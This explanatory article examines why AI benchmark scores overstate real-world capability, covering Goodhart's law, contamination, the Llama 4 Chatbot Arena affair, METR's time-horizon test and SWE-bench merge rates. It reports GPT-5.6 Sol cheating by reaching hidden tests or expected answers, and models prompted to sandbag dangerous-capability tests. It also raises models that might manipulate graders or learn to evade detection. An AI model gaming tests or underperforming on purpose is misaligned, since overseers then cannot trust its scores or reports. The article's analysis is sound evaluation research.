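# When AI benchmark gains do not carry over to real-world advantage or safety

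## What a benchmark score claims about the world

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems and track their progress. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, trace the word to land surveying, where a groove gave surveyors a reference point for measuring heights. Developers now run benchmarks throughout a model's development and advertise the scores at its release, and the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by the risk they pose to society. People who use the scores mostly care about the outcome a score is supposed to stand for, such as software that works, a patient who makes the right decision, a lead over a competitor, or a system that behaves safely. A benchmark gain carries over when that outcome improves too.

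GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school maths problems, is a simple case. A made-up question of the same type is "A teacher buys 4 boxes of 12 pens, gives away 15 pens and divides the rest equally among 3 classes. How many does each class get?" The system under test writes a short answer, and a grader decides whether it counts as correct. Here the grader is a program that accepts only an exact match with the stored answer, 11. On other benchmarks the grader is a person or another AI model. The score is the share of questions the system gets right.

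*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) uses GSM8K to distinguish a benchmark's task and metric from the phenomenon they together represent. In GSM8K, the task is school word problems, the metric is exact match, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Nobody can observe the phenomenon directly, so people use the score as a proxy, a measurable substitute for what they care about.

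### From score to outcome

Suppose a system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the measurement (75% correct) from the evaluation that interprets it (the system is proficient at competition algebra) and from the claim that someone then makes. The score is reasonable evidence for the claim that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but weak evidence for the claim that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The further a claim goes beyond what was measured, the more evidence it needs.

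Most decisions about AI depend on outcomes several steps removed from a benchmark score. A headline score is evidence of an ability. That ability may bring success in a real setting, with its messy inputs and time limits, and that success may improve the result for the user or organisation. Such improvements may add up to a strategic advantage, meaning a lasting gain in a company's or country's position relative to its rivals. For a safety test, the final outcome is safe behaviour instead. For example, someone might count a model's harmful answers to medical questions and conclude that the model is ready for patients.

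A gain can shrink at every step. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an insurer replaces the AI model it uses to process claims with a newer one.

| Step | What the insurer could measure | Old model | New model | Gain in points | Pass-through from the step before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Public benchmark questions answered correctly | 60% | 80% | 20 | n/a |
| Ability | Newly written questions of the same kind | 58% | 73% | 15 | 75% |
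| Success in the real setting | Real claim files handled correctly | 50% | 59% | 9 | 60% |
| Result for the organisation | Claims settled without staff redoing the work | 40% | 43% | 3 | 33% |
| Strategic advantage | Lead over a rival that bought the same model and gained 2 points | 0 | 1 | 1 | 33% |

Pass-through is the share of a gain at one step that appears at the next. Multiplying the shares (0.75 × 0.60 × 0.33 × 0.33) gives about 0.05, so about one point in twenty of the original gain reaches the end. No single step in the table looks alarming, and a critic who examined only one would miss most of the loss.

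Pass-through concerns gains, not levels, so a benchmark's scores could be 20 points too high for every system and the whole gain could still carry over. Researchers disagree about whether scores can rank systems correctly even where the levels are misleading. The share of a gain that carries over can also be negative or greater than one. If the insurer stops checking the model's work once errors fall below some limit, a small improvement in the third row could produce a very large one in the fourth. The units also change further down the chain, from percentages of questions to money or illness, and then only proportional changes can be compared.

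### How the links break

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability or property it is said to measure. A test can produce high scores with almost no construct validity, as a medical case retold by Eriksson and colleagues shows. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found in 2019 that an image classifier identified collapsed lungs on X-rays with high accuracy by spotting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Most of the X-rays that showed a collapsed lung also showed a drain. Without the images that showed drains, the classifier's performance dropped by over 20%. Patients whose collapsed lungs nobody has noticed yet have no drain, so the classifier was weakest on the cases where a hospital would most want its help.

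When a model's training data contains a benchmark's questions or answers, a problem called contamination, a high score is no longer reliable evidence of ability. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Eriksson and colleagues report that the model regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021 but none of the easy problems added later. It had probably memorised the earlier answers. GSM8K has a milder version of this problem. Models do significantly worse on new questions of the same kind, which Bean and colleagues consider a likely sign of contamination, though they still judge the benchmark generally valid for grade-school maths.

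Contamination can happen without cheating or a leak. When a whole field spends years trying to beat one test, it keeps the methods that happen to suit that test, which has much the same effect as leaked questions. Outsiders often can't check for contamination. In an October 2024 survey cited by Eriksson and colleagues, developers had reported the overlap between training and test data for only 9 of 30 models. One remedy is to keep the questions secret. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST announced a testing programme that holds its data where developers cannot reach them, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Secret questions make a score better evidence of ability, but they don't show whether that ability carries over to real-world advantage or safety.

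Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it handles in use. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school competition that forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how it handles the larger, less convenient numbers in an engineering calculation, even if the model had never seen an AIME question in training.

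### Goodhart's law

The faults described so far could exist in a test that nobody was trying to beat, but pressure to score well adds others. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

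*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits the law into four mechanisms. In its basic model, a decision-maker wants a high value of a goal $G$ but can see only a proxy $M$, so they accept whatever has $M \ge c$ for some threshold $c$. With benchmarks, $M$ is the score and $c$ might be the minimum score for releasing a model.

*Regressional* Goodhart is what happens when $M = G + \text{noise}$. Choosing the highest $M$ also selects for lucky noise, as a basketball team that drafts on height alone will find. If ability and noise are independent and both follow a normal distribution, with variances $\sigma_G^2$ and $\sigma_N^2$, a model that scores $d$ points above the average has an expected true lead of

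$$d \cdot \frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2 + \sigma_N^2}.$$

If the error in a benchmark score varies as much as the quality being measured, half of a top system's lead is expected to be luck. Every inexact measure has this problem, but it is the mildest of the four effects because anyone who knows the size of the error can correct for it. How mild it is depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect stays very weak when the error is normally distributed. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, however, proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the top values of the proxy. On a benchmark with that kind of error, the higher score among the very best scorers tends to belong to the worse system.

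*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a range where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. A wind gauge that is accurate in ordinary weather may read too low in a storm beyond its design limits, so its readings no longer track the damage. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this variant is harder to anticipate than the regressional one because the change comes suddenly, without any sign in the normal range.

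*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on something that correlates with the goal but does not cause it. For example, a teacher who drills general test-taking skills raises marks on two tests but weakens the relationship between them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an AI example in which longer answers tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long. A model trained to grade answers may learn to favour length, and a system optimised against that grader then produces longer answers that are no better.

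*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. In the standard story, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and residents bred cobras to collect it. With AI, the second party can be a company that wants a good score, or the system itself if it manipulates its grader. The 2022 paper describes its models as too weak for such manipulation and warns that its results might not hold for stronger ones.

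*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional effect hardly resembles what Goodhart was describing. Both objections seem fair, but the distinctions between the categories still matter in practice because the remedies differ. Adding test questions reduces noise, for example, but doesn't stop people from gaming the benchmark.

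### How carefully researchers build benchmarks

Bean and colleagues examined how often benchmark developers guard against such faults, in a review the University of Oxford announced in November 2025. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of the conferences and 2020 to 2024 for the other three. They then searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 articles. An AI model, GPT-4o mini, screened out articles that did not fit the criteria, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers chose 445 of those to examine in full.

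Only 16.0% of the 445 articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In the other 84%, readers cannot tell whether one model's lead over another is more than chance. While 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Roughly two articles in five therefore gave a definition that most researchers would accept. *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), the Oxford Internet Institute's press release for the review, says that around half the benchmarks lacked clear definitions, which does not distinguish disputed definitions from missing ones.

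Just 23 of the articles in the review, about one in twenty, checked their benchmark results against a more realistic setting, for example by comparing a medical exam score with how much the model helps doctors in practice. The review's main text gives the share as 31.2%, but its codebook shows that this figure also counts 119 benchmarks that the reviewers judged realistic in themselves. Nearly all the other articles introduced their benchmarks without measuring any later step in the chain from score to outcome.

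Bean and colleagues conclude that nearly every article had a weakness, and that weak links between a test and what it is meant to measure can lead to unsupported scientific claims, misdirected research and policy without good evidence. They consider the problems fixable and offer eight recommendations, including defining the phenomenon, sampling tasks representatively, checking for contamination and reporting uncertainty. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, Bean quotes an academic reviewer who called the advice "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper".

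The percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest. Two reviewers read each of 46 articles, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of those that get the most attention. The review measured how much care went into the benchmarks, not whether their results were wrong, so a benchmark without error bars may still predict real performance well. The figures do establish that for most published benchmarks, nobody had checked whether they did.

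Official guidance is new. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, issued a best-practice document that excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reviewed about 110 studies from 2014 to 2024, looking beyond the design of individual tests to the system that produces them. They list nine kinds of problem, several of which involve incentives. Companies use scores to attract customers and investors, researchers need top scores to publish, and a benchmark can become standard because a popular model happened to appear alongside it. Writing for themselves and not the Commission, they conclude that benchmarks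 are ill-suited to provide, alone or even primarily, the assurances about capability and safety that policymakers want. Their review is useful for identifying what can go wrong, but it can't show how often these problems occur because they sought out papers mainly about the failings of benchmarks.

Most of these faults make a system look more capable than it is, but scores can also be too low. A model that solves a logic puzzle but breaks a minor formatting rule gets no credit, even though its answer would have satisfied a person. A model may also fail a task on most attempts and succeed on a few, so a single attempt understates what a patient user could get from it. Low scores can also be deliberate. In a 2024 study that Eriksson and colleagues describe, van der Weij and colleagues prompted GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities. Both models did,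 while maintaining their scores on harmless tests. For a regulator who relies on tests of dangerous capabilities, a score that is too low is a more dangerous error than one that is too high.

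## Gamed scores: Chatbot Arena and METR's time horizon

Developers and models can both raise a score without improving what it is meant to measure. Meta's Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, drew attention to how developers used Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots. In June 2026 the nonprofit research group METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different results, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

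### How votes become ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and gets two answers side by side, from models labelled only A and B. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor then picks one of four options (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad), and the site shows the models' names only after the vote. A company's reputation therefore can't sway the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), by the site's creators Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, reported over 240,000 votes and good agreement between visitors and expert raters. Visitors also write new prompts every day, which makes memorising answers harder than on coding tests with fixed, public questions. The research organisation LMSYS first ran the site, which was later renamed LMArena and then Arena.

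A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used for sports rankings. It gives each model $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

The site estimates the model strengths that best fit all the votes, then converts them to a scale like that of chess ratings, where every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten. On that scale, a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of decisive votes, and one with a 20-point lead about 53%. A gap of several places on the leaderboard can therefore reflect a very slight preference among voters.

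The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly by using their results against shared opponents. This works only if the votes are a representative sample and the kind of contest stays the same. If Tom beats Susan at chess, and Susan beats Ronald at chess and tennis, we have learned something about Tom's chances against Ronald at chess but nothing about his chances at tennis.

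### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

On 5 April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) announced two new models, Scout and Maverick, and advertised an Arena score of 1417 for Maverick, enough for second place. The announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was not the version Meta released for download.

Testers soon noticed that Maverick performed differently elsewhere, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena published over 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. Its answers tended to be long and heavily formatted, with many emoticons. Maverick fell to fifth when LMArena applied "style control", which statistically adjusts for features such as length and formatting. LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd by 12 April.

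LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained its models on test questions. He attributed their uneven quality to services that were still setting the models up. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as The Decoder reported. LeCun was not a neutral source, since he was leaving to found his own company and harshly criticized Meta's AI operation, but his account of the Arena score is consistent with Meta's own announcement.

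The released model was better than 32nd place suggests. The Decoder noted that the score differences were often small and that older Qwen 2.5 models ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiled from seven other benchmarks, Maverick scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o and a few points below DeepSeek's V3. Maverick did badly on long texts. In a test of story comprehension at 120,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), it got 28.1% right, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got 90.6%.

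### Choosing the best of 27

Later in April, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some developers had been testing many unreleased variants on the Arena under anonymous labels, seeing the scores in private and publishing only the best one. The paper drew on records of 2 million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

Meta tested the most private variants. Singh and colleagues counted 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, against 10 from Google, in contests they collected between January and March 2025. Meta tested another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43. The abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* in the NeurIPS 2025 conference listing keeps the figure of 27 but attributes it to "one provider". LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes six of the paper's claims, but not the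 count of Meta's variants.

Publishing the best of many scores raises the published score even when all the variants are equally good. Suppose 27 variants have the same true rating, and their measured scores vary around it by chance, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each variant then has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than 20 points above its true rating. The chance that at least one of the 27 does so is $1 - 0.977^{27}$, or nearly one in two. On average, the best of $n$ such scores exceeds the true rating by $\sigma \cdot e_n$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $e_n$ is the expected maximum of $n$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For 27 draws, $e_n$ is about 2.0, so the developer's published score would be about 20 points too high on average.

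| Equally good variants tested | Expected bonus if chance spreads scores by 5 points | Expected bonus if chance spreads scores by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 8 | 15 |
| 27 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 11 | 22 |

A developer allowed to test ten variants can expect roughly 70% of the bonus that testing fifty would bring.

An experiment by Singh and colleagues gives an idea of the real spread. They entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling LMArena they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had an error margin of about ±20 points, or a standard deviation of about 10 if these are the usual 95% intervals. LMArena replied that the gap is ordinary statistical noise because the margins overlap. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only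 the higher score is exploiting that noise.

The two sides disagree more about the size of the effect. LMArena estimates the bonus at around 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, which matches a spread of 5 points in the table. Singh and colleagues report their simulation's result inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena objects that Singh and colleagues chose the simulated spread themselves, so the result is not evidence about Arena. The objection is sound because the bonus is proportional to the spread. Singh and colleagues couldn't calculate how much Meta gained because they had no access to the scores of its private variants. Voting noise alone would suggest a gain of 10 to 20 points.

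The bonus from a lucky score also shrinks as new votes come in. If a model starts with a 20-point bonus and then collects as many new votes as it had before, the expected bonus falls to 10 points. LMArena is right about this too, although a launch gets most of its publicity in the first few days.

If voters really prefer one version of a model, more votes will confirm the difference. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, one scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models in between, although the error margins again overlapped slightly. LMArena considers private testing beneficial because it helps developers find the version that people like best.

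The main disagreement is whether the version people like best is the better one. Llama 4 is evidence that it may not be. A 20-point bonus from luck would typically move a model by a handful of places, so luck probably explains little of the difference between 2nd and 32nd. The customised style probably explains most of it, which would make this a case of causal Goodhart. Extra votes remove luck but don't correct for a style that voters reward.

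### Who sees the votes

Arena also gives developers data they can train on. Developers who run a model on their own servers see every prompt that visitors send to it, but those whose models run elsewhere could often request only 20% of the data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests on its busiest day, compared with at most 3.3% for one from the startup Reka.

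Old prompts help a developer prepare for new ones because visitors often submit the same prompts. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. To measure how much such data help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of one small model on mixtures containing 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o choosing between each copy's answers and those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, did not improve (66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%).

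LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI grader and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show a gain on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation might not hold for a model trained on Arena data, because any proxy can fail once someone optimises for it. The flat MMLU result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a chatbot can become more useful in conversation without learning more exam answers. The experiment shows what a developer could do with the data but isn't evidence that any company did it.

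Retiring models can also distort Arena's rankings. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had all but stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. The share of prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to little more than half by January 2025, so a model that left early keeps a rating it earned on a different mix of prompts. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through changed the final ranking.

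Arena's prompts aren't typical of everyday use either. Its visitors are disproportionately software developers, and a sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none that mentioned Chaucer.

Most of the paper's authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that Arena showed Cohere's model less often than its rivals, and they disclose both facts. LMArena also had an interest in the dispute, since it was defending its own product.

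### What the operators changed

LMArena rejects the charge of secret favouritism. On 1 March 2024 it published rules for testing unreleased models, under which developers would get their results privately, along with up to 20% of the votes (LMSYS, 2024). LMArena says any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. But it also promised to state explicitly in future that developers may test several variants at once, which suggests the old rules hadn't made this clear. Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories.

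LMArena then changed its rules in stages. By mid-2025, its *Chatbot Arena Policy* explicitly allowed testing several variants and promised a public list of retired models from 15 June. In September 2025, LMArena began marking scores based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes came in, which directly addresses the lucky bonus.

By April 2026, Arena required developers who wanted a score before public release to confirm in writing that the tested model was identical to the one they would release. Under its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena removes a model from the leaderboard if the two turn out to differ. That rule would have covered the Llama 4 case. In May, Arena corrected for two biases in votes from a new type of contest, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. One favoured the answer on the left, and the other favoured models from the company whose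 model had answered earlier in the conversation. In June, Arena added a leaderboard for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps. This leaderboard also draws on users' actions, such as whether they download the finished file.

Singh and colleagues mainly wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants. They also wanted a fixed limit on how many variants a developer could test at a time, for example three. Arena adopted neither proposal. Under a later 2026 version of its rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena still lets developers test multiple variants and sends them the results privately. Readers of the leaderboard therefore can't tell whether a model was a developer's only candidate or the best of thirty.

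### What second place was worth to Meta

Meta could advertise the rank for about a week before the released version's result appeared. The rank probably had little effect on ordinary users, because Meta put Llama 4 into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram on the day of the announcement, and people there got the model whatever its rank. It mattered more to outside developers choosing a model to build on. They received the version that ranked 32nd, and The Decoder described their reports at the time as mixed.

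Slashdot's later summary of an interview with LeCun, *'Results Were Fudged'*, recalls that critics widely called Llama 4 a flop at launch. According to LeCun, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, lost confidence in everyone involved and "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization" (quoted in Small, 2026, *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as ‘Young’ and ‘Inexperienced’*). In April 2026 Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company was keeping it mainly for its own products instead of letting anyone download it, as it had with earlier models.

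These accounts describe reputation and internal decisions, and none includes user numbers. It is impossible to tell from them how much of the damage came from the Arena affair and how much Maverick's poor handling of long texts would have done anyway. Still, they make it unlikely that second place brought Meta a lasting advantage.

### Three time horizons for one model

People chose and tuned the version of Llama 4 that was entered in Chatbot Arena, whereas in METR's test the model itself gamed the score. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the time horizon is not how long the model can keep running. A model with a ten-hour horizon at the 50% rate might need only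 minutes for a task that takes a skilled human ten hours, and it fails at such tasks half the time.

The test has over 100 software tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day. METR fits a curve to the results in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $\beta$ sets how steeply success declines, and $h$ is the time horizon, since the chance of success is 50% when $t = h$. If a model succeeds at more than half of even the longest tasks in the test, $h$ is longer than any of them and must be extrapolated from the curve.

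METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate for GPT-5.6 Sol than for any public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. The time-horizon estimate depended on how METR treated those runs.

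| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

A made-up example shows how much the rule for counting cheating can matter. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four and fails three without cheating, and cheats on the other three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% (four out of seven) if METR drops those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. For the same ten runs, the first rule puts the time horizon below the length of these tasks and the other two put it above.

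METR considers none of its three numbers a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure treats the model as unable to do tasks it might have solved honestly if the shortcut had been closed, and the resulting 11.3 hours is too high if METR missed any cheating. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do and gives nearly seven working weeks from tasks that take a day at most. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and the resulting interval spans less than two working days to more than five working years.

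METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the task instructions can change a model's cheating rate, so the same model might get a different time horizon under a slightly different set-up.

METR instead judged the model's capabilities from benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and could not fully automate AI research. The standard rule's result of 11.3 hours fits that conclusion. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts that result roughly level with that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind that of its Claude Mythos. But OpenAI, the model's developer, supplied some of METR's evidence and had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions,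 but also tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly, because this suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch more dangerous tendencies. A future model with a much lower rate of detected cheating could worry METR more, since it might have learned to avoid detection instead of becoming honest. METR says that a standard pre-release test isn't enough to determine which happened, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

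## SWE-bench Verified: passing tests and mergeable code

A coding score can overstate how useful a model is even when the model doesn't cheat. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from open-source projects, was the standard benchmark for coding agents from its release in August 2024 until early 2026. Its automated grader runs tests on the model's code. In a real project, the developers in charge of the code, called maintainers, may reject code that passes every test.

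### How a task works

Each task starts from a real problem report. One came from a user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, who noticed that a function for solving equations of the form $x^n \equiv a \pmod p$ missed the solution $x = 0$ when $a$ is divisible by $p$. A developer submitted a fix and new tests as a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. A maintainer then merged it into the main code.

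For the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, researchers collected bug reports and their human-written fixes from 12 Python projects. The model gets the text of a report and the project's code from before the fix, but not the fix or the tests. It writes a patch, a set of edits to the code, and the grader runs two groups of tests on the result. The first group failed before the human fix and should now pass, which indicates the bug is gone. The second group passed before the fix and should still pass, which indicates the patch has broken nothing else. If any test fails, the model gets no credit.

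Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, often because the tests required things that weren't in the issue report. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a cleaner set. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

Most of these tasks are small. Reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of them and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52% (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can fix small, clearly described bugs in well-known Python code, but much weaker evidence that it can design a new system or work in a company's private code.

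### Scores up to February 2026

Scores have risen since the early results. Brand and Denain give 23% or 33% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 62% or 70% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. The two figures for each model come from different scaffolds, the software around a model that supplies its tools and instructions. For one version of DeepSeek's R1, the choice of scaffold changed the score by almost 25 points. Some of the rise in scores therefore came from better scaffolds. The research organisation Epoch AI says in *SWE-bench Verified* that upgrading its own scaffold in February 2026 significantly improved models' results.

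The best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. On 23 February, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same. It gave faulty tests and contamination as its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Two weeks later, METR published evidence of a different problem, the quality of the patches that passed the tests.

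### What maintainers would merge

For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Two maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. The patches covered 95 of the 500 tasks and came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch, but concedes they could sometimes have guessed.

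The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68%. Maintainers differ in their judgement, so METR treats 68% as the result that good code can expect and divides each model's merge rate by it:

$$\text{adjusted rate} = \frac{\text{raw rate}}{0.68}.$$

If maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, the adjusted rate is 0.34 / 0.68, or 50%. The automated scores don't need this adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

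After the adjustment, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Raw merge rates were between a third and a half of the automated scores. Dividing by 0.68 raises this to between a half and almost three-quarters, so maintainers would reject about a quarter to a half of the patches that pass the tests, depending on the model. METR summarizes this as roughly half, which is the upper end of the range.

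The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. There would still be an average gap of about 16 points with a 55% baseline and about 30 points with an 81% baseline. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the baseline too high and the gap too wide.

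Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and others broke code elsewhere. The most serious failures passed every test but didn't solve the reported problem. The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on 60 of METR's tasks, compared with 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share of its patches that maintainers accepted hardly rose. Most of the improvement came from patches that passed the tests but were rejected only for code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models.

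Whether the gap is growing matters more for judging progress than how large it is. METR's evidence that it is growing is weak. Merge rates improved by 9.6 points a year less than automated scores, but with a standard error of 5.5, the difference is not statistically significant by the usual threshold. When METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, merge rates improved faster than automated scores.

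METR also converted both measures into 50% time horizons.

| Model | Time horizon by hidden tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The individual figures are rough because most of the tasks are of similar length. METR considers it well established that the tests overstate the time horizon by a lot, but draws no conclusion about whether the two measures are growing at different rates.

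Joel Becker, a co-author of METR's study, said that gaps of this size close quickly when AI capabilities double every three to six months, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. At that pace, Claude Sonnet 4.5's successors would need roughly 8 to 16 months to raise the maintainers' figure from 8 minutes to 50. This estimate assumes that the ability to write mergeable code improves as fast as AI capabilities in general, and METR's data cannot settle whether it does.

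METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. The models had one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The review was also artificial, since maintainers couldn't run the project's automatic checks. METR told them to ignore the usual requirement to include tests, which favoured the models.

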